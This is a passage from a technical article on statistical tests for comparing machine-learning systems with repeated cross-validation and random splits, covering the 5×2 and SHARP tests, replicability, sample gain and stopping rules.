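The test's power also looked better in those simulations, where it was close to the best of the valid tests. This is compatible with the poor detection rates for the image networks, because even one of the best available tests can miss most differences when the study sets are small.

### The 5×2 cross-validation test

Dietterich proposed a test that avoids overlap by design. The evaluator randomly divides the pool into two halves, trains on each half and evaluates on the other, and does this five times. If D_A and D_B are the two differences from one division, their variance estimate is (D_A − D_B)²/2. The evaluator divides the first difference from the first division by the square root of the average of the five variance estimates, then compares the result with a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

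The two evaluation sets in a division share no items, so for fixed systems the estimate captures the full variance σ² of a half-pool score. This is the correct variance for the numerator, which is also a single half-pool score. However, the other nine differences do not contribute to the estimated lead.

In the running example, the denominator is about 0.043. A first half with a lead of 0.05 gives a t of 1.15, far below the critical value of 2.57. But the lead on the first half could easily be anything from −0.01 to 0.11, so t could be anything from about −0.2 to 2.5. Alpaydin's *5×2 F-test* reduces this dependence on the first split by using all ten differences in the numerator:

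F = (sum of the ten squared differences)/(2 × sum of the five variance estimates).

For the running example, F is typically about 1.8, with a p-value of about 0.26.

Both tests controlled false positives in the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, and the F-test had more power than the t-test. The t-test's confidence intervals were so wide that they contained the true difference almost every time instead of the intended 95%. Neither test works on an ordinary table of random half-splits, because the evaluator normally scores only one half of each split.

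### Repeated k-fold cross-validation

For k-fold cross-validation, the ratio of evaluation to calibration items is 1/(k − 1). If the evaluator repeats it r times, there are k × r scores, and the corrected variance is

s² × (1/(k × r) + 1/(k − 1)).

With ten repetitions of ten folds, the term in brackets is 0.01 + 0.111 = 0.121, which is almost exactly right for fixed systems. With a single run, the correction makes the standard error about 1.45 times too large, because the folds share no evaluation items and so there is no overlap to correct for.

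The formula applies to individual fold scores. Some studies first average the folds within each repetition and then apply the correction to the averages. Zeng and colleagues found that this leads to a high false positive rate. The averages vary much less than individual fold scores, and they are identical when the systems are fixed and the folds are the same size. Their standard deviation is then zero, so any lead produces an infinite test statistic. A paper that lists "ten scores from tenfold cross-validation" should therefore state whether the scores come from ten folds or ten repetitions.

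### Replicability

A second evaluator who has the same items but draws new splits may reach a different verdict. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, say that a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random partitioning. Bouckaert defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on the same data reach the same verdict. If i of n runs find no significant difference, the estimate is the share of all pairs of runs that agree:

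(i(i − 1) + (n − i)(n − i − 1))/(n(n − 1)).

In the running example, the corrected test is significant for about 12% of all possible sets of 20 half-splits, because both the mean and the standard deviation vary from set to set. Two evaluators who each draw their own 20 splits would therefore reach the same conclusion about 79% of the time. With 100 splits each, the share of significant sets falls to 2% and agreement rises to 96%. Using more splits adds little power, but it makes the result depend less on which splits were drawn.

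High replicability does not make a test valid. The uncorrected t-test on 1,000 splits is almost perfectly replicable.

Bouckaert recommends a method that works on a full table of repeated k-fold scores. It sorts the fold differences within each repetition from largest to smallest, then averages the differences at each rank across repetitions. Ten repetitions of ten folds yield ten averages, which go into an ordinary t-test. Sorting preserves the spread that a typical single run would have, while averaging makes the result more stable.

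In the simulations, this test had a false positive rate of 4.5%. Its lowest average replicability was about 91%, compared with 67% for a rank test on random splits. The false positive rate comes from only one pair of classifiers on synthetic data, so the method needs broader testing. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) reports that Bouckaert and Frank found the 5×2 t-test unsatisfactory and opted for the corrected resampled t-test.

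### The SHARP test

Zeng and colleagues propose to estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. Their *SHARP test* (Split-HAlf RePeated) works as follows:

1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Run k-fold cross-validation separately inside each half.
3. Average the differences between the systems within each half, which gives one number per half.
4. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.
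5. Estimate the variance and correlation of these numbers, and use them to test the overall average.

The two halves of one division share no items, so their numbers are independent and half their average squared difference estimates σ². Numbers from different divisions do share items, and half their average squared difference estimates σ²(1 − ρ). Comparing the two estimates reveals ρ. In the running example, they are about 0.0019 and 0.0009, so ρ is 0.5. With J divisions, the variance of the overall average is

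σ² × (1/(2J) + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

This gives a standard error of 0.031, the same as the item results give. The published version of the test estimates both quantities assuming that the systems are equally good.

SHARP kept the false positive rate near or below 5% in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. Its 95% intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time. With five folds, it detected real differences more often than any other valid test, averaging 27.8 percentage points more than the 5×2 t-test. Its advantage over the corrected t-test was small and disappeared in the second set of simulations.

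The test assumes that every pair of numbers from different divisions has the same correlation and that the numbers' joint distribution is roughly normal. A more serious limitation is that the models train on less data. With 200 items and five folds, each model learns from only 80, and the algorithm that is better at that size may not be better at full size. In the experiment by Eve and colleagues, DenseNet121 was more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 24 or 80 training images but less accurate with 240. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest the corrected t-test as an alternative for small samples. SHARP also requires new training runs, so a reader cannot apply it to a published table.

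### The empirical test of differences

Another test, the *empirical test of differences*, uses only the signs of the split differences. Its p-value is twice the share of splits won by the system that wins less often. If A wins 19 of 20 splits and B wins one, the p-value is 2 × 1/20 = 0.10. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, which used 300 fold scores, the test controlled false positives but had very little power.

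With only 20 splits, the test can produce false positives more often than its 5% level allows. It can be significant at that level only if one system leads in every split, but this happens in roughly 10% of pools when fixed systems are equally good. The test is also too lenient when the correlation exceeds 0.5, which happens for fixed systems if each split evaluates more than half the items.

| Test | Can a reader apply it to published scores? | False positives in simulations | Main weakness |
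|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t-test | Yes, if the split sizes are known | Above 5% in some scenarios | Assumes the correlation |
| 5×2 t-test or F-test | Only if the study used this design | Controlled | Low power, especially the t-test |
| Sorted repetitions with a t-test | Only with every fold score from repeated k-fold | 4.5% | Tested on few comparisons |
| Empirical test of differences | Yes, if there are many splits | Controlled with 300 scores | Very low power |
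| SHARP | No | Controlled | Trains on less than half the pool |

For most published tables, the corrected resampled t-test is the only practical choice, ideally with its break-even correlation.

### Three published comparisons

*Regimes*, the study of an automated loop for improving an AI system, acknowledges that its pooled summary overstates the sample size. It uses five random sets of 100 questions from a pool of 500. For fixed systems, the mean of the five scores has 0.36 times the variance of a single set's score, so the 500 pooled results carry as much information as about 278 independent questions. If only the five split scores were available, the corrected test would divide the ordinary t by 1.5. With 4 degrees of freedom, the ordinary t would then have to exceed 4.2 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

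A study of graph learning, in which models learn from networks of connected points, handled repeated splits better. It reduced 60 split differences to six gains, one per dataset, which suits a claim that the method works on other datasets. However, a test on six gains is coarse. Its two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.031, and if one gain is negative, a sign test gives 0.22.

Zeng and colleagues likewise recommend a Wilcoxon test on dataset-level differences for more than five datasets, but warn that its power is low with fewer than ten datasets. For two to five datasets, they suggest running a valid test within each one and checking informally whether the results agree.

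A study of peptides reports a p-value of 0.002 over ten random seeds. This is the smallest two-sided value that a sign or signed-rank test can give for ten paired differences (2/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00195), and it means that the same method did better with every seed. Twenty seeds with the same pattern would give a p-value of about 0.000002, even with no additional peptides.

The seeds changed the models' random starting values, so the result is good evidence that the advantage does not depend on a lucky start. It does not show that the advantage would hold for new peptides. Applying the corrected t-test to these scores would not help, because the test estimates the uncertainty due to items from how much scores change when the evaluator redraws the evaluation set. Differences between seeds on the same evaluation set do not measure that uncertainty.

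### What to publish

The best remedy is a file with one row for each evaluated item in each split. Each row should include an item identifier, the split number, both systems' results and, if items come from the same person or document, a group identifier. For metrics such as F1 or AUC, readers also need the correct answers and the systems' decisions or scores. The file should also list the calibration items for every split. If the systems are calibrated, raw outputs for these items allow readers to repeat the calibration.

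Such a file is small. In the running example it has 20 × 100 = 2,000 rows, and because A and B are fixed, 200 rows and a list of the splits would be enough. The questions or patient records can stay private, since the tests need only arbitrary identifiers and results.

If an evaluator can't release item results, a few summary numbers still help. For two fixed systems with right-or-wrong scores, the counts 24, 14 and 162 are enough for an exact test. For other averages, the evaluator can publish √Σu_i², where u_i is item i's contribution to the average lead. This is the standard deviation of the lead under the shared-sign permutation test, so dividing the lead by it gives an approximate z-score. If items come in groups, the evaluator should add up the contributions within each group before squaring.

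A table of split scores should list the paired difference for every split, the pool size, the calibration and evaluation sizes, and whether the systems were refitted. It should also define "±". Zeng and colleagues ask for the number of folds and repetitions, the name of the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and the number of values tested. The number of values matters because a test after fivefold cross-validation repeated 100 times can use either 500 fold scores or 100 averages, and the corrected t-test is suitable only for the 500 fold scores.

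## How many splits to run

Running more splits lowers the standard error, but only to a limit set by the items they share. In the running example, the standard error of A's lead is 0.043 with one half-split, 0.034 with five, and close to the floor of 0.031 with 20. For systems that need calibrating or training, repeated splits can reduce the standard error even more than scoring every item once.

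### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues express the benefit as the *sample gain*, which is how many times larger a single evaluation set would have to be to match the precision of R splits (they write K for R). With 100 evaluation items per split, a gain of 5 means that the average over the splits is as precise as one split with 500 evaluation items.

Measuring the gain takes far more data than an ordinary study has. The team drew small study sets from large datasets and split each one repeatedly, holding out a fifth of the items for evaluation. They also scored every trained model on at least 100,000 separate items to get its true performance almost exactly. The noise in a split is the gap between the model's score on the held-out items and its score on the larger set. The team repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 new study sets in the simulations, and on 50 for each real task, to measure how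 much the average gap varies.

| Model | Task | Gain, 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | simulated | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (200 averaged decision trees) | simulated | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | simulated | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | simulated | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| DenseNet121 | tissue images | 4.7 | 7.8 | – |
| MobileNetV2 | tissue images | 4.6 | 7.6 | – |
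| WideResNet101_2 | tissue images | 5.3 | 11.1 | – |
| BERT | reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | – |
| XLM-RoBERTa | reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | reviews | 2.9 | 6.1 | – |

The random-features model is a ridge regression on 50 random transformations of the inputs, redrawn at every fit. In the review task, a fine-tuned language model predicts a customer's rating from 1 to 5. The figures for real data are rough. WideResNet101_2's gain of 11.1 has a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.7, and with only 50 study sets the estimates tend to be slightly too high.

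All the gains in the table were still rising after five splits. Stopping there is a common rule of thumb when each split evaluates a fifth of the items, because cross-validation has then scored every item once. A gain of 15 is possible even though the whole pool is only five times as large as one evaluation set, because after 200 splits about 40 different models have scored each item. If these models make different mistakes, averaging their results on an item removes noise in the same way as collecting several answers per item from a language model.

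The sample gain leaves out variation that comes from the training pool itself. If a pool happens to contain unusually good training examples, the models in all splits improve together, and subtracting each model's true performance removes this shared improvement. The gain therefore describes how precisely repeated splits measure the models trained on this pool. The omitted variation matters a great deal for claims about a learning algorithm over fresh training sets. Eve and colleagues note that the covariance between splits is typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller after the subtraction than before. A gain of 11 therefore does not prove that the corrected resampled t-test assumes too high a correlation.

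### Finding the better algorithm

The team also used the same experiments to test whether repetition helps to rank learning algorithms, where the variation between training sets does matter. They took the average performance over all study sets as the truth, then checked how often a single study set gave the right order. Across the 16 comparisons with a significant true difference, one split gave the right order in 24% to 78% of runs, and 20 splits gave it in 56% to 100%. Using 20 splits did better in every comparison, and in six of them it gave the right order in all 50 runs.

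The improvement was largest for moderate differences. With study sets of 300 images, MobileNetV2 was truly 0.9 percentage points more accurate than DenseNet121, and it ranked first in 46% of runs with one split and 82% with 20. With 100 images, DenseNet121 was truly more accurate by 0.8 points, but using 20 splits instead of one only raised the share of runs with the correct order from 56% to 60%. Models trained on so few images vary too much for 20 splits of one small pool to reliably detect such a small difference. Ranking two models correctly is also easier than showing that their difference is significant, since the corrected test rarely found these differences significant.

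In one comparison, using more splits changed which model was likely to rank first. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was on average 0.6 points more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa, but XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits because its average was pulled down by a few training runs that failed badly. A single split ranked BERT first only 24% of the time, and enlarging the evaluation set didn't help. Sets of 20 splits usually included some of the failed runs and ranked BERT first 56% of the time. A team that would notice and restart a failed run might still reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

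### Predicting the gain from a few splits

Training 20 or 200 models is expensive, so it helps to know early whether more splits are worthwhile. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called the *redundancy*, ω, which needs only the study's own items:

1. Run three to five splits and save the loss on every evaluation item, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.
2. For each pair of splits, take the items that both evaluated and measure how strongly the two models' losses on them are correlated.
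3. Average over the pairs and multiply by the evaluation set's share of the pool. The result is ω.

The expected gain is then

gain ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)ω).

Splits are highly redundant for ExtraTrees because its averaged trees make nearly the same predictions in every split, so the losses have a correlation of about 0.9. With a fifth of the items in each evaluation set, ω is 0.18. The formula predicts a gain of 20/(1 + 19 × 0.18) = 4.5 for 20 splits, and the measured gain was 4.3. Running 200 splits takes ten times the computation but raises the predicted gain only to 5.4.

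Redundancy is low for the small neural network when its settings are tuned separately on each split. The resulting networks differ, their losses have a correlation of about 0.14, and ω is 0.028. The formula predicts a gain of 13.1 for 20 splits, close to the measured 14.2, and a gain of about 30 for 200 splits.

Fixed systems have the highest possible redundancy because they get the same result on an item every time. The correlation is therefore 1, and ω equals the evaluation share, so the gain cannot exceed 1 divided by that share, which is 2 for half-splits.

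The formula leaves out the train/test coupling, which matters most in tiny studies. In the simulations with only 5 or 10 training items, the gains from 20 splits were 2.2 to 4.0, well below the formula's prediction for most models.

A high ω is a good reason to stop, while a low one only makes it reasonable to continue. The team sorted 12,150 simulated runs by their redundancy after three splits. None of the runs in the highest third came from a setting where 20 splits had a gain of 8 or more, but only about a third of the runs in the lowest third came from a setting with a gain of at least 7. The statistic requires a metric that averages over items, so it can't be used with AUC or F1. To compare two systems, an evaluator could use the paired differences in place of the losses, since the same argument applies to any average over items.

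### Stopping when two analysts would agree

More splits keep improving agreement between analysts after precision about new items has leveled off. In the running example, if two analysts each draw their own 20 half-splits, there is a 95% probability that the leads they report will differ by at most 0.019, which is more than a third of A's lead.

*Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2024) reports such disagreements in published economics data. One study estimated whether information about jobs improved employment among 890 trainees in India. Each estimate already combined five folds, but when the folds were redrawn, the middle 90% of estimates still ranged from 0.094 to 0.131, enough to change whether the effect was significant. Another study used tenfold cross-validation to choose which of 48 characteristics to use in predicting support for political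 candidates. When the folds were redrawn, the two most common outcomes were keeping 14 characteristics and keeping none.

Their remedy is a stopping rule. The analyst chooses a tolerance ξ and an error rate β, such as 0.05, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw at least ten random splits (or ten complete rounds of cross-validation) and calculate the result of each.
2. Average the results. Estimate the variance of this average by dividing the variance across splits by the number of splits.
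3. Stop if the estimated variance is at most ½ × (ξ/z)², where z is 1.96 for a β of 0.05.
4. Otherwise, add one more split and return to step 2.

If two analysts follow the rule on the same data, the chance that their averages differ by more than ξ is about β. The rule includes the factor of ½ because the difference between the two averages has twice the variance of either one.

The expected number of splits is 2s²(z/ξ)², where s is the standard deviation across splits. In the running example, s is 0.0307, so agreement within 0.01 takes about 72 splits and agreement within 0.001 takes about 7,200. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many splits. This is practical for choosing a threshold from stored scores, but rarely for training models.

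Ritzwoller and Romano recommend estimating s from 20 or 30 trial splits and choosing a tolerance small enough to require more than 500 splits. In the running example, this means a tolerance of about 0.004 or less. With fewer splits, the rule may stop too early because the first few results happened to be similar. On the Indian data, with a tolerance of 0.001 for the p-value, the rule used 861 rounds of fivefold splitting on average. Two independent applications agreed within the tolerance 94.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%. For the political candidates, thousands of rounds led to the same 14 characteristics with a probability of 99.9%.

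The tolerance restricts how much analysts' results disagree, but it does not restrict their error. It also does not apply to new items, and neither does an interval from the bootstrap over splits. A dishonest analyst can still repeat the whole procedure until they get a result they like, although the rule makes this slower and reduces what they can gain from it.

### Checking whether a p-value would be reproduced

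An analyst who has already run some splits may want to know whether the verdict would hold with a new set. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* proposes a measure, δ, for this purpose. If the first analyst's p-value is p, a second analyst who uses new splits of the same data has about a β chance of getting a p-value above p + δ.

The measure rests on a theorem about t statistics. The difference between the two analysts' t statistics is approximately normal, and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. For a simple average whose item-level standard error hardly changes from one set of splits to another, the calculation amounts to this:

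1. Calculate the average lead, its item-level standard error, the t statistic and the p-value.
2. Divide the standard deviation across splits by √R, then by the item-level standard error. Multiply by √2 to get the standard deviation of the difference between the two t statistics.
3. Multiply this by 1.645 for a β of 0.05, and subtract the result from the size of the t statistic.
4. Convert the reduced t statistic into a p-value. The increase over the original p-value is δ.

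In the running example with 20 splits, t is 1.59. Reducing it by 0.51 raises the p-value from 0.11 to 0.28, and δ is 0.17. With 1,000 splits, the p-value rises only from 0.10 to 0.12.

The measure is most useful for results that are barely significant. Suppose that 20 half-splits of another pool of 200 items give a t statistic of 2.2 and a p-value of 0.028. Subtracting 0.51 from t raises the p-value to 0.09, so a second analyst using different random splits could well find no significant difference. If t stayed at 2.2, running about 95 splits would lower that higher p-value from 0.09 to 0.05.

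The theorem lets both the number of items and the number of splits grow, and the paper suggests choosing a number of splits comparable to the number of items, which would be about 200 for the running example's pool. An analyst can use the stopping rule to decide how many splits to run, and δ to check a number already chosen.

### How much of the pool to evaluate

A larger evaluation set makes each split's score more precise but leaves fewer items for calibration. The variance factor from the same paper, (1/π + R − 1)/R, measures how much repeated splitting reduces this conflict, where π is the share of items evaluated in each split and R is the number of splits. A factor of 1 corresponds to the variance when every item counts equally.

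| Share evaluated | Calibration items out of 200 | Factor, 1 split | 5 splits | 20 splits | Splits needed for 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.45 | 180 |
| 20% | 160 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 5 |

With a single split, evaluating a tenth of the pool instead of half leaves 80 more items for training but makes the variance five times as large. Running enough splits removes this loss of precision but takes more computation. A team that trains models should therefore usually evaluate a tenth or a fifth of the pool in each split and run many splits. An even split is sensible for setting a single threshold, which needs few calibration items and takes almost no time.

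Very small evaluation sets can make F1 or AUC erratic or impossible to calculate. A tenth of 200 items is only 20, which may include just one or two from a rare class. Two such sets share only two items on average, which is too few to estimate the redundancy usefully from a handful of splits.

### Random splits or repeated cross-validation

Tenfold cross-validation reaches a variance factor of 1 with ten fits, each trained on 180 of 200 items, because it evaluates every item equally often. Random splits of the same size need 180 fits to come within 5% of that variance. More folds leave more items for training, but the gain shrinks quickly. Going from two folds to ten raises the training share from 50% to 90%, and going from ten to 20 raises it only to 95%.

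Eve and colleagues compared the two designs on study sets of 300 tissue images. With five fits, one round of fivefold cross-validation had a higher gain than five random splits for all three networks, most clearly for DenseNet121 (6.3 against 3.5). With 20 fits, the differences were within the margin of error, and random splits had slightly higher gains for two of the three networks. The advantage of equal counts therefore matters most when only a few fits are possible.

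Cross-validation usually also makes analysts agree sooner. For stable refitted models, Ritzwoller and Romano show that the total number of fits needed for a given tolerance hardly depends on the number of folds, so ten times as many folds need about a tenth as many rounds. They find the conventional choices of two, five or ten folds suitable. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* recommends a small number of folds and as many rounds as the computing budget allows.

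Random splits are still better when the calibration set must be small. A company that will label only 40 items before setting a threshold should calibrate on 40 items in each split, but ordinary cross-validation always calibrates on at least half of the pool. Random splits also let the evaluator stop after any number of fits, while with cross-validation the evaluator has to finish the current round to keep the counts equal.
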